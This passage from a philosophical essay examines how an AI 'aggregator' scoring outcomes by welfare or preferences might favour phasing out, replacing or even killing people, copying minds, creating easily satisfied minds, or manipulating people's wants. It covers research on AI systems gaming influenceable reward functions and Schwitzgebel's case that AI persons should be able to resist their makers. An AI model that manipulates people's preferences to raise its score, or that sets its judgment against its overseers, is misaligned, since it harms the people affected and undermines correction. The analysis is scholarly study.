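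This could prevent an aggregator from choosing ENLARGE just because its designers were too sure of the total rule. But while the candidate rules disagree about ENLARGE, they all rank PHASE OUT at least as high as KEEP. An aggregator following Eckersley's advice might therefore ask people how large the next generation should be, yet rule out KEEP without asking anyone.

Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful agent that is certain of its open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and that an agent with uncertain objectives won't, unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Both conjectures are plausible but unproven. An uncertain aggregator might treat people whose wants use up a lot of resources as that kind of threat, because they lower the score under most of the rules it would consider.

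### Does uncertainty between the rules protect anyone?

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, examine a way of acting when we don't know which axiology is right. Give each rule $k$ a probability $p_k$, and choose the option with the highest expected moral value:

$$\sum_k p_k V_k(y)$$

The rules use different units, so we also have to decide how much a point under one rule is worth under another. The choice between KEEP and PHASE OUT doesn't depend on the probabilities or the units. No rule in the table ranks KEEP above PHASE OUT, so no weighted sum of the rules' scores can either.

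*Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics?* suggests that if all axiologies supported the same climate policy, the puzzles of population ethics would be irrelevant in practice. Relying on their agreement is reasonable if the theories are likely to make different mistakes. In the worked example, they all leave out the same thing, so their agreement is weak evidence that PHASE OUT is better.

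When the rules conflict, the decision may not follow the rule we think most likely to be correct. Greaves and Ord show that as the number of possible people grows, the total rule and critical-level rules come to dominate the decision, because the amount at stake under the other rules they consider doesn't grow in the same way.

For example, suppose an aggregator gives the average rule 99% probability and the total rule 1%, using the units in the table, and can create either KEEP or a population of digital minds at welfare 1. KEEP scores 8.2 points higher under the average rule, but the aggregator will choose the digital minds if there are at least 1,732 of them. Counting each point of average welfare a thousand times as heavily raises that threshold only to about 813,000, which may not be many if minds are easy to copy.

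Spreading probability over several critical levels gives the same ranking as using their probability-weighted average. If an aggregator thinks levels of 0 and 10 are equally likely, it ranks options as it would with a critical level of 5. The table shows this, since 420 is halfway between 920 and −80. Giving weight to high critical levels could therefore prevent a vast number of barely happy minds from deciding the outcome, but it wouldn't stop the aggregator from replacing the forty.

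Greaves and Ord consider whether these results discredit the method, since almost no one thinks that a tiny probability that setting cats on fire is extremely good should decide what we do. They reply that the total rule deserves more credence than the view about cats, probably at least 1%, and compare relying on it to insuring a house against an unlikely fire. This comparison seems fair for preventing extinction, but it is less convincing when the aggregator would be using somebody else's resources.

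Uncertainty can help the forty only if at least one of the rules counts the loss of a group as bad in itself. Suppose an aggregator gives such a rule 10% probability and the total rule 90%. KEEP then beats PHASE OUT only if the new rule scores it more than 720 points higher, measured in the total rule's units. That margin is 78% of all the welfare in KEEP. To beat ENLARGE as well, KEEP would have to score more than 11,520 points higher than ENLARGE under the new rule.

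### Killing people to replace them

So far, the aggregator has chosen only who will be born, but the same formulas can also favour killing. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) describes a case where someone can kill everyone on Earth and replace them with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines. If the replacements would have even slightly more welfare in total, utilitarians who maximise total welfare must call the killing right. In another version, the victims already live in a paradise without suffering.

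Philosophers often reject negative utilitarianism, which aims only to minimise suffering, because it would imply that we should kill everyone to prevent suffering. Knutsson argues that this is a double standard, because those who prefer ordinary utilitarianism have at least as much to explain.

Suppose the forty people in the worked example are halfway through their lives. Each has had 4 of their 8 points of welfare and used 20 of their 40 units. Killing them loses 160 points and frees 800 units, enough for eighty new people at welfare 10, so total welfare rises from 920 to 1,560. Replacing them in this way also counts as an improvement under the variable-value rule in the table and under any critical-level rule with a level below 8.

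Under the average rule, the killing makes things worse if the average includes everyone who ever lives. The forty who are killed still count, as people whose lives went badly, so the average falls from 9.2 to 8.7. However, more than two hundred replacements would raise it above 9.2. The average also rises, to 10, if it includes only the people still alive after the killing.

Person-affecting views protect the forty better from being killed. The forty already exist and would lose half their lives, while the eighty newcomers will exist only if the killing takes place. Narrow and wide views both count this loss against the killing, because each living person's counterpart is that same person. However, what Thornley calls soft views sometimes permit harming existing people to create others whose lives would be good enough, so those views may not rule out the killing. The views that best protect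 the forty from being killed are therefore either indifferent to phasing them out or in favour of it.

One utilitarian reply is that replacement might not be so bad. Knutsson quotes Tännsjö, who imagines humanity making way for wiser and happier successors, until every light in the sky is a blissful robot. But Tännsjö may have meant a peaceful, gradual change. Knutsson also thinks killing to prevent something terrible is easier to justify than killing to create more happiness.

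Another reply is that killing everyone would almost never turn out for the best. People would resist, the plan might fail, and cooperation usually achieves more. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, one participant said that acting on such a plan would be monomaniacal and overconfident, and that committed consequentialists would have wanted to bind themselves against it in advance. Knutsson answered with the case of a totalitarian leader powerful enough to dominate everyone. The practical reply is weakest when nobody can resist the agent, which could be true of a very capable aggregator.

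Utilitarians can also say that people do the most good by developing a firm disposition not to kill, rather than by calculating each time. Knutsson points out that this doesn't make killing wrong when it would maximise welfare. And if anyone should calculate, it is presumably someone making a decision with enormous stakes. Designers could still build an aggregator that never kills, whatever its formula recommends, but they would be relying on a separate prohibition rather than on the axiology.

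### When minds can be copied

Person-affecting views protect existing people by treating them differently from people who might be created. Copying people makes that distinction hard to draw. Thornley adapts a case of Parfit's in which surgeons can split Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, have her memories and personality, and her stream of consciousness continues into each.

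If Anna doesn't split, she will have a life worth 80. If she does, she will have 70 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty will each have 100 afterwards. Anyone who holds a person-affecting view has to decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra people, whose welfare doesn't count in the usual way.

If both are extra, only Anna's 70 counts in the usual way, and most person-affecting views say that she must not split. But the split seems good for Anna. If only Lefty survived, Anna would clearly be better off than with 80, and it is hard to see how also surviving as Righty could make her worse off. Calling just one of the two extra would be arbitrary, since Lefty and Righty are alike in every way that matters.

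We could count Lefty and Righty at half weight each. Thornley tests this with a case where Anna has 10 before the split, and then Lefty has 90 and Righty has 10. This again seems better for Anna than 80 without a split, because she and Lefty alone would have 100. A split that gives Lefty and Righty 60 each seems better still, because it is more equal and has more total welfare. But at half weight it scores $10+30+30=70$, which is less than 80, so on this view Anna should not split.

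The remaining answer is that neither is extra and both count fully. Thornley shows that person-affecting views then face the problems they were meant to avoid. If they add up welfare, they can require everyone with a wonderful life to split into a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Defenders might reply that this is better for the people who split, since each survives many times over, but Thornley doubts that this makes the result much easier to accept. Person-affecting views could avoid the result by not adding up welfare, but other views could avoid the original problems in the same way.

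Brain splitting is science fiction, but copying would be routine for digital minds. Suppose one of the sixty is digital and her computer is failing. An aggregator that treats a single copy as the same person, but two copies as extra people, would move her to one new machine but not to two, even if the second machine were free. An aggregator that counts every copy fully has a different problem. Suppose each copy needs one unit of resources and has a welfare of 1. The 1,600 units that give the forty 320 points between them could run 1,600 copies of her, for 1,600 points. The aggregator would then give the forty's resources to copies of a single person, and would classify all of those copies as someone who already existed.

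## Counting preferences that the aggregator has created

An aggregator that can create digital minds can design new ones instead of copying existing minds, and it can choose what the new minds will want. If it scores outcomes by how many preferences it satisfies, it can raise the score by creating minds that want the world to be as it already is, as well as by changing the world to fit people's preferences.

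In *Preferences*, Fehige and Wessels (1998) use "possible preferences" to mean preferences whose existence depends on what we do. Births, deaths, persuasion and upbringing all affect which preferences exist. The designers of an aggregator have to decide whether satisfying a preference that the aggregator created counts as an achievement.

### Minds that are easy to please

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine digital minds whose only wish is for someone to press a particular red button at least once, or for at least fourteen stars to exist. The first wish takes a moment to satisfy, and the second is already satisfied. If preferences are just whatever helps to explain a goal-directed system's behaviour, these minds could have them without being conscious.

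Suppose a mind of this kind takes one unit of resources to run, and wants there to be at least one star, at least two stars, and so on up to ten. One option, STARS, would spend the budget of 2,200 units on 2,200 such minds, which would have 22,000 satisfied wishes between them. One could object that the ten wishes are really one, since anyone who gets ten stars also gets nine. The aggregator could avoid this problem by scoring each person by the share of their wishes that it satisfies, but STARS would still beat ENLARGE by 2,200 to 220.

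*Upgrading moral theories to include complex values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI programmed to maximise preference satisfaction would exterminate humanity and replace it with creatures that are easier to satisfy. Whether killing raises the score depends on the population axiology, but the aggregator could neglect people without killing anyone. The 1,600 units that satisfy 320 wishes for the forty could instead run 1,600 star-wishing minds, which would have 16,000 satisfied wishes.

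Shulman and Bostrom also consider minds with superhumanly strong preferences. Such preferences are harder to define because comparing their strength across agents raises the same difficulty as in Harsanyi's lottery. Giving every agent's preferences equal influence would stop unusually strong ones from dominating, but a digital thermostat might then count as much as a person. Weighting preferences by bargaining power would avoid this, though Shulman and Bostrom warn that it comes close to "might makes right". It would also do little to help the forty if the aggregator controlled all the resources.

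### Credits and debits

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Fehige argues that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, other things being equal. Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. Her wish comes true, but we don't seem to have done her a favour. On this view, which Fehige calls antifrustrationism, frustrated preferences make the world worse, but we "don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*).

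The table compares this rule with two that give credit for satisfied wishes. As before, it covers only the next generation.

| What the aggregator counts | KEEP | PHASE OUT | ENLARGE | STARS | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied wishes | 920 | 1,000 | 2,200 | 22,000 | 0 |
| Satisfied minus frustrated wishes | 840 | 1,000 | 2,200 | 22,000 | 0 |
| Frustrated wishes only, as losses | −80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

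Under antifrustrationism, STARS scores no better than PHASE OUT, which removes the reason to create large numbers of contented minds. But KEEP still comes last, because the forty are the only people in the table with unmet wishes.

When everyone has ten wishes, counting only frustrated ones is the same as using a critical level of 10, so it has the same problem with adding people. It ranks adding seven people who get none of their ten wishes above adding the forty. When the number of wishes varies, the rule also counts against people who want a lot. Someone who gets 990 of a thousand wishes scores −10, the same as someone who gets none of ten.

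It also ranks a world with nobody in it as highly as PHASE OUT, and above KEEP. Living people's wishes for the future provide some protection against this result. If each of the hundred people alive today wants there to be a next generation, having none frustrates a hundred wishes, more than the eighty that KEEP frustrates. However, two generations like KEEP would frustrate 160, so an aggregator that counted both generations might still rank having no more people higher.

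Peter Singer considered a similar view, in which creating a preference enters a debit in a "moral ledger" and satisfying it merely cancels the debit. He objects in *Practical Ethics* that even the best life leaves some wishes unfulfilled, so the ledger implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born. Fehige accepts implications of this kind. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* points out that such views can still count it as bad to deprive beings who already exist.

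An aggregator could combine the two approaches by giving credits for wishes that living people already have and only debits for wishes that it creates. It would then have less reason to neglect living people in order to create star-wishing minds. But when choosing the next generation, it would still count the forty people born under KEEP as eighty debits.

### Filters on which preferences count

Another approach still counts satisfied preferences but leaves some out. Parfit discusses one such filter in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines telling someone that he will make their life go better by injecting them with an addictive drug that brings no pleasure. They will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which they can satisfy at once because he will give them ample supplies. If we add up satisfied desires, the addict's life has improved, but almost everyone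 would rather not be addicted.

Parfit therefore distinguishes adding up separate desires from counting only "global" preferences, which are about one's whole life or a substantial part of it. Someone who would rather live without the addiction has a global preference against it, however often they satisfy the daily craving. Counting only global preferences gives the right answer about the drug, and it would somewhat protect the forty against persuasion if they value a life that includes their costly wants.

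A mind whose only desire is that fourteen stars exist has no view of its life as a whole, so this filter would exclude it. But its designers could easily add a preference for spending its whole life in a universe with at least fourteen stars. The filter works for the addict because we can ask what the person wanted before the injection, but a newly created mind had no preferences before its designers chose them.

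Requiring second-order endorsement has the same weakness. This test counts a preference only if the person also wants to have it, which excludes many cravings. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could probably pass it. Designers could make a mind that wants the button pressed and also wants to have that desire.

Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* describes how to get round the test for existing people too. If someone wants to keep a certain desire, the aggregator can change that higher-order preference first and the desire afterwards. A preference that nobody interfere with that very preference would be harder to get round, since changing it violates it. But an aggregator could still find the violation worthwhile if it led to enough satisfied preferences elsewhere.

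Requiring preferences to be reasonable looks like the filter most likely to exclude buttons and stars. The usual example of an unreasonable preference is a man's obsession with counting the blades of grass on lawns. But philosophers disagree even about this case, and Rawls, who made the example famous, concluded that counting grass was good for the man.

A strict version of this filter would still admit minds with ordinary human wants. Shulman and Bostrom point out that virtual reality could supply close equivalents of love, knowledge, friendship and achievement, so a digital mind could want all of these and be very easy to satisfy. Excluding wants because they are easy to satisfy would be worse, since it would exclude the wants of the sixty. Whoever decides which wants are reasonable might well exclude the forty's wants for land and quiet, on the grounds that they take too much from everybody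 else.

*Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* proposes limiting which beings we create instead of which preferences we count. On this view, we should mostly create beings with complex "humane" values, even if simpler beings would have more total welfare. The welfare of any simpler beings that do exist still counts, which is a reason not to create them. The post allows exceptions, such as companion animals whose benefits to people outweigh their drawbacks.

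One commenter objects that this would mean refusing to give up one happy human for a trillion happy mice. The commenter also criticises a rule the post adds to avoid circular rankings, that a population with negative total welfare is never better than one with positive total welfare. If creating one happy human would reduce animals' welfare by 50 points, the theory permits it when other animals have 100 points between them, even in a distant supercluster of galaxies, but forbids it when there are no other animals. In the worked example, this filter doesn't distinguish KEEP from PHASE OUT, because the sixty and the forty both have humane values.

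### Changing the wants of living people

The aggregator can also leave the population alone and change what its members want. Preference utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most preference satisfaction, leaves open whether to increase satisfaction by changing the world or by changing people. Zinke thinks that changing people is sometimes right, as when a teenager called Ann longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents should interest her in painting or sport instead. Years later, Ann wants a honeymoon in the mountains and her husband wants one by the sea. They can't afford both, and persuading one of them to want the other's choice seems better than leaving one disappointed.

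Zinke also describes a "preference adjustment machine". It deletes every unsatisfied preference of anyone plugged into it, then gives them the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, they will be delighted that it is. Preference utilitarianism seems to imply that everybody should be plugged in, which most people would find hard to accept.

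To separate these cases, Zinke offers, as an illustration, the rule that we should satisfy the preferences people actually have and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. This rule protects Ann from the machine, but it doesn't protect the forty. Satisfying everyone's wishes in full would take 2,600 units, 600 for the sixty and 2,000 for the forty, and the aggregator has only 2,200. As with the couple planning a honeymoon, the preferences can't all be satisfied together, so the rule would allow the aggregator to remove the forty's eighty unmet wishes. Zinke doubts that preference utilitarianism could justify such a rule anyway, because the reasons for it seem to involve autonomy, which the theory doesn't value for its own sake.

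The aggregator's reasons to interfere with people's wishes depend on whether it counts the satisfied ones or the frustrated ones. Suppose 920 wishes are satisfied and eighty are not. If the aggregator counts satisfied wishes, deleting the eighty unmet ones leaves the score at 920, and it has to install eighty satisfied ones to reach 1,000. If it counts only frustrated wishes, as antifrustrationism does, deletion alone raises the score from −80 to 0. Antifrustrationism therefore gives it no reason to install new wants but a strong reason to remove frustrated ones. The aggregator could keep counting a frustrated wish after deleting it, but it would then need a way to ignore wishes that people had outgrown. Parfit writes that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, and that he no longer wants this. It isn't clear that the old wish should still have any weight.

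People also adjust their wants without anyone designing the change. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster named the resulting wants "adaptive preferences", after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster objects to this adjustment because it happens without the person's awareness. He contrasts it with deliberately shaping one's own character, for example by learning to enjoy a simpler life.

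The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a more troubling case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme raised the issue with them, they apparently didn't consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. An aggregator that counted frustrated wishes might have found little to improve there. Nussbaum proposes judging a society partly by what people can do and be, including whether they can live in good health, instead of relying on what they say they want.

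A standard like this would be harder for the aggregator to game, since persuading people to want less wouldn't make them healthier. But somebody has to write the list, and the forty's unusual wants may not be on it. Adaptation also isn't always bad. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess has adapted to circumstances, but it would be odd to discount the love of chess for that reason. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences that people endorse on reflection, but an aggregator that can shape preferences can probably also shape what people endorse on reflection.

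### Scoring an AI by preferences it can influence

An AI can acquire a reason to manipulate people without having planned to. In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of an algorithm that chooses what to show people and scores itself by their clicks. It can raise its score by making its users more predictable. People with extreme political views may be easier to predict, so the algorithm may push users towards extremes.

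Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set this problem out formally. Reinforcement learning usually scores an AI's actions with a fixed reward function. In their model, the reward function $R_\theta$ depends on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, and the AI's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world. Designers then have to choose whose state of mind does the scoring. Two natural choices are

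$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the AI's action. The first sum scores each step by what the person wants at the time, and the second scores every step by what the person wanted at the start.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further one scores 100. If the AI maximises the first sum over three or more steps, its best policy is to convert him. They also prove a more general result for cases with one irreversible change of preferences. If the AI can get a higher long-run average reward after the change than without it, every optimal policy over a long enough period causes the change.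 An aggregator planning for several generations would be especially likely to meet this condition.

Scoring by original preferences avoids this, but can make things worse for someone whose original preferences were bad. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and if he gives up those beliefs, it will convert him back. It can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's poet into a man called Derek, whose great ambition is to write poetry but who would hate it once he started. An AI that maximises his original preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one.

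Suppose the aggregator persuades the forty to want things that take one unit each instead of five, and then gives each person 10 units instead of 40. That is enough to satisfy ten of each person's new wants but only two of their old ones. Counting by the new wants therefore favours persuading them, once those wants have lasted long enough, while counting by the old wants favours leaving them alone. This resembles the choice between the resulting-people and present rules, except that here the same forty people exist in both outcomes.

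Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including ones that use the preferences people would have had without the AI, or a single privileged set of preferences such as those CEV would identify. They find that each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI can do very little. The most cautious, ParetoUD, allows the AI to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. That would stop the aggregator from persuading the forty and cutting their resources. But it also means that an action can be ruled out because of preferences nobody holds. If the aggregator could make someone want famine, that possible preference might prevent it from distributing food.

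Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, and that influence on preferences is neither avoidable nor always bad. They would let an AI improve people's well-being as long as it meets several constraints. One is that people should endorse what happened when they look back on it. Another limits how far and how fast the AI may shift their preferences, compared with a baseline policy $\pi_0$. At each time $t$, the shift under the AI's policy $\pi$ is

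$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)=d\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\bigr)$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the two expected sets of preferences. The shift must stay below a maximum at every step, and the sum of the shifts must stay within a budget.

The two constraints seem to work better together than separately. The forty might later endorse their own persuasion because the aggregator had persuaded them to, so the limit on influence has to prevent persuasion that strong. The overall budget also limits slow persuasion that a limit on each step would miss. But the formula compares expected preferences, so an aggregator could satisfy it by tossing a coin to choose which of two opposite directions to push someone hard in. The two possible shifts would cancel out on average.

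The choice of baseline matters too. Kanwal and Tran suggest that minimal intervention might be an appropriate baseline in some settings, and a human tutor in education. They concede that a no-intervention baseline isn't enough where people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. Nussbaum's villagers raise a similar difficulty, since leaving their wants alone would have left their deprivation unchallenged.

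We don't know how much current AI systems change people's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalised model gradually moves users' wishes towards commercially or politically useful ends and then appears to serve them. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people what they had written roughly 22 months earlier about how AI models should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. This is some evidence of stability, though people may be inclined to agree with their own earlier answers, and the question covered only how they wanted AI to behave. The result also doesn't show how well their preferences would withstand a system with an incentive to change them.

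Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think it is unclear what aligning an AI with someone's preferences means once those preferences change. They propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role and that its stakeholders negotiate. We expect a good assistant not to talk clients into wanting less, even if they would end up more satisfied, and a similar standard could forbid the aggregator from persuading the forty. But people whom the aggregator creates have no earlier preferences for it to respect, so the standard would have to specify which preferences it may give them.

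## Judging whether people's preferences may be designed

Philosophers have argued about whether a creator may give a new person any preferences the creator likes, mostly by discussing robots that enjoy housework. In these examples, the robots are persons who can reason, have feelings, and matter morally as much as humans do.

### A robot that loves laundry

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, imagines a robot that gets as much pleasure from clean laundry as humans get from sex, and so hopes to do your washing. In his view this is not slavery, because slavery requires work against the worker's will. He defends only designing a new being from scratch, and thinks it plainly wrong to give someone who already exists servile desires they would have rejected. His defence therefore covers the newcomers an aggregator creates, but not changing the desires of the forty who already exist.

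*Designing People to Serve* defends making robots that want to serve us, partly on the ground that they chose their wants no less than we chose ours. Petersen imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that can make a person to almost any specification, including someone with an unusual love of mathematics. Natural selection might produce such a person in the distant future, and nobody would call them less free than we are. The machine could make an exact molecular copy of that person, and Petersen argues that the copy must be as free as the original. He sees no reason to treat a love of laundry differently. We didn't choose to want food either, and a person designed to love laundry could reason themselves out of washing, as Gandhi reasoned himself out of eating.

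Petersen also thinks the launderer has a good life, since they deeply want to do laundry and have plenty of it to do. We would have duties to them, as to any other person. If they lost interest, it would be wrong to make them carry on. If the laundry ran out, we ought to dirty some clothes for them to wash.

Suppose, though, that a life of laundry is less fulfilling than a life of sculpture. Petersen asks whom we would wrong by pressing the button that creates the launderer. We can't wrong the launderer, who didn't exist before having those desires, and pressing the sculptor's button would have created someone else. This is the non-identity argument again, and Petersen admits that it has odd implications. In the fairy tale, the miller's daughter promises her firstborn to Rumpelstiltskin. Without the promise she would never have married the king and that child would never have been born, so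 the promise seems to harm nobody.

Petersen therefore concedes that if we can press only one button, it may be wrong to press the launderer's, because that would produce less well-being than pressing the other. But if we can press both, creating the launderer adds an extra worthwhile life. If adding such a life were wrong, he argues, only people who could expect to have the very best children would be allowed to have any.

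The defence relies on the non-identity argument only to answer the complaint that the launderer's life could have been better. Even if the launderer is no worse off, an objection to how they came to have their wants, or to the maker's reasons for choosing those wants, might succeed.

In the worked example, Petersen's concession works like the same-number principle. It permits PHASE OUT and may require it, unless the loss to the forty people alive today counts for more.

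### Authorship and equality

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to the genetic enhancement of children, arguing that it would compromise their autonomy and their equality with others. Maciej Musiał developed this objection into a reply to Petersen. Danaher (2019) describes and criticises that reply in *The Ethics of Designing People*.

The argument about autonomy depends on the assumption that living with the result of someone's intention is different from living with an accident. A man who is shorter than he would like to be can blame luck. If his parents chose his height, he knows he is living with their plan. Ordinary parents have plans too, but they mostly press them on a child who can already object, whereas designed preferences are in place before the child can object.

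Danaher doubts that lacking a designer gives ordinary people authorship of their own lives. Evolution and culture shape our desires, he argues, and those desires aren't more our own because no particular person chose them. He also points out that a society able to design people's desires could probably change them on request, so a designed person who disliked their purpose might be able to get rid of it.

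Musiał's argument about equality is harder to answer. The designed person depends on the designer in a way that the designer doesn't depend on them, and differs from people who weren't designed. Others may treat them as inferior, and they may come to see themselves that way, which Musiał thinks interferes with forming an independent identity. Religious believers might reply that God designed all of us, but that wouldn't create the same inequality because it would apply to everyone.

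Petersen's example of molecular copies doesn't rebut this argument, because two physically identical people can still have different standing in a society, as a citizen and a serf might. But the argument depends on how people treat one another. If everyone treated the launderer as an equal, the only remaining concern would be the launderer's knowledge of having been made for a purpose. Danaher grants that it could be disconcerting to learn that you exist to do somebody's ironing. He sees no such problem with designing a person to be more intelligent and imaginative and letting them decide how to use those abilities.

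### Slavery and the maker's motives

Mark Walker thinks that servants designed to be willing are still slaves. In 2006 he imagined the Mary Poppins 3000, a robot nanny whose makers ensure that it is satisfied only when looking after a particular family's children. It begs for the chance to do so. Walker calls it a "happy slave" because its makers have taken away its ability to choose a plan for its own life. He assumes that dictating somebody's life can enslave them even without force.

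Petersen replies that the nanny is not merely a means to its employers' ends, since it also pursues its own, as a shopkeeper does when serving a customer. Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, gives another reason to resist the comparison with slavery. A blank mind has no values for its designer to override, unlike a student whose professor slips her a mind-control pill.

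Chomanski finds a closer parallel in a professor who meets a first-year student with no career plans. Over several years, he gets her to love philosophy and tolerate turgid prose because he wants someone to continue his work. He then steers her into graduate school without mentioning other careers that would suit her. This seems wrong, but nobody should go to prison for it. Chomanski concludes that the law should generally permit people to create artificial servants, except perhaps extremely servile ones, even if doing so is immoral.

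On Chomanski's view, the professor's fault is one of character. Chomanski argued in 2019 that anyone who designs a servant shows the vice of manipulativeness, being too ready to arrange other people's choices for them. He assumes that an act can be wrong because of the attitude behind it, even if it leaves nobody worse off. The non-identity argument therefore doesn't defeat his objection, and he finds Petersen's claim that the servant isn't harmed quite convincing.

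It is hard to say how much steering is too much. A maker could avoid steering by letting a random process pick the newcomer's wants, but the process might pick a wish to hurt people. Ruling out that wish is also steering, and most of us would insist on it. So the objection needs an account of which reasons justify choosing somebody's wants. Protecting other people is presumably one of them, while getting one's shirts washed is more doubtful. If an aggregator gave newcomers easily satisfied wants in order to raise its score, one could defend this as a favour to them, since they would get everything they wanted. If the aggregator has no character of its own, the vice would belong to whoever told it to maximise that score.

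### Wanting only what others want

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that creating AI servants who want nothing except to serve would impair their autonomy, even if they were joyful, free to leave and never involved in anything immoral. He grants these conditions to make the case as favorable as possible to Petersen's side.

This assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's relations with others, and that it depends on how they came to have their desires. Both assumptions are controversial. Bales supports the second with a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student and Beth is not, so the dean hypnotises Beth into becoming Ann's psychological twin. Their minds now match in the relevant respects, but Ann seems autonomous and Beth doesn't. If that's right, Petersen can't infer that the machine's copy is free just because the original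 is.

However, Beth already had desires that the dean overrode, while a new mind has none to override. Bales therefore also looks at what the servants want. They want to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human wants to eat, so every desire they have derives from somebody else's. He compares them with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She doesn't respond to her own value as a person. Bales thinks that deliberately creating somebody with no independent desires treats their agency as a tool.

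Bales answers the non-identity argument as Woodward did with the airline agent, by arguing that people can wrong somebody without making them worse off. His example is a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table. But the wife already exists and has made a choice, so the example doesn't show that creating somebody can wrong them.

Bales draws on Smolkin's view that we wrong people if we create them without one of the central goods that a flourishing life requires, and he counts autonomy among these goods. His case therefore depends mainly on whether a joyful servant who could leave, but never wants to, lacks something that a flourishing life needs. He admits he may be projecting a human need onto a different kind of mind.

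The objection doesn't apply to every designed mind. On Mele's theory, a mind that wanted to help humans could still be autonomous if it also had many other desires, including some it could give up. Bales suspects it is acceptable for a creator to choose someone's goals if the aim is that person's flourishing and they have plenty of room to decide how to pursue it.

People born under PHASE OUT would mostly pass this test, because they want ten things for their own sake, and those things happen to be easy to provide. But Bales also holds that people are less autonomous if they were given their desires because those desires suit their creator, whatever the desires are. That could apply to people whose wants are easy to satisfy if the aggregator chose those wants to make its own task easier.

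### Happiness without self-respect

In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, an "Artificial Friend" called Klara is devoted to a girl named Josie and would gladly die to make her life a little better. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that nobody should build such a being. By "safe" he means that people can rely on an AI not to act against human interests, and by "aligned" that its goals match theirs. His argument runs as follows:

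1. An AI that is safe and aligned can't give up the values its makers chose for it, or revolt if they oppress it.
2. If an AI matters morally as much as a human does, it ought to be capable of both.
3. So nobody should make an AI of that kind safe and aligned.

One might reply that Klara could rebel but would never choose to. Schwitzgebel therefore offers a version in which persons should also be inclined to question their makers' values and to resist oppression. He bases this on self-respect, which he considers good in itself. If you saw a train full of passengers in a mirror and then recognised one of them as yourself, it would be strange to conclude that this passenger alone deserves no respect.

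Petersen compared willing robots to people who are content to wash dishes for a living. Schwitzgebel sees nothing wrong with a robot that chooses such work to serve its own interests, but that robot would leave if conditions got bad enough, so it wouldn't be fully safe or aligned. Similarly, a soldier may admirably throw himself on a grenade to save a child, but he would be making a mistake if he gave his life to spare a comrade a 5% risk of death. A fully aligned person would make even that sacrifice if humans wanted it.

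Klara might be glad to exist. Schwitzgebel replies to this point with a case in which two parents have a child, planning to give it nine happy years and then kill it painlessly so that they can spend their money on other things. The child might prefer this to never existing, but the parents still act wrongly. The comparison is imperfect, since the killing violates a right the child has by then, and nobody kills Klara. But it shows that being glad to exist doesn't automatically excuse what a creator planned.

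Petersen could also ask why adding Klara makes the world worse, even if a self-respecting robot would have been better. Schwitzgebel answers by picturing a whole society of masters and happy slaves, and he thinks we should give up any moral theory that approves of it. This will persuade people who already find such a society revolting, but he accepts that classical utilitarians, who care only about pleasure and suffering, will probably disagree.

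The first premise also depends on a strong definition of safety. An AI that cooperated with humans but resisted serious abuse would fail Schwitzgebel's standard, though many people might find it safe enough. He allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as when creating one safe and aligned superintelligent person is the only way to save humanity. Otherwise, he advises building safe and aligned systems only if we know they lack humanlike moral standing.

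His argument isn't an objection to PHASE OUT as it stands, because people whose wants are easy to satisfy can respect themselves as much as anyone. It would apply if the aggregator also made them unable to object to its decisions.

### When there is no undesigned default

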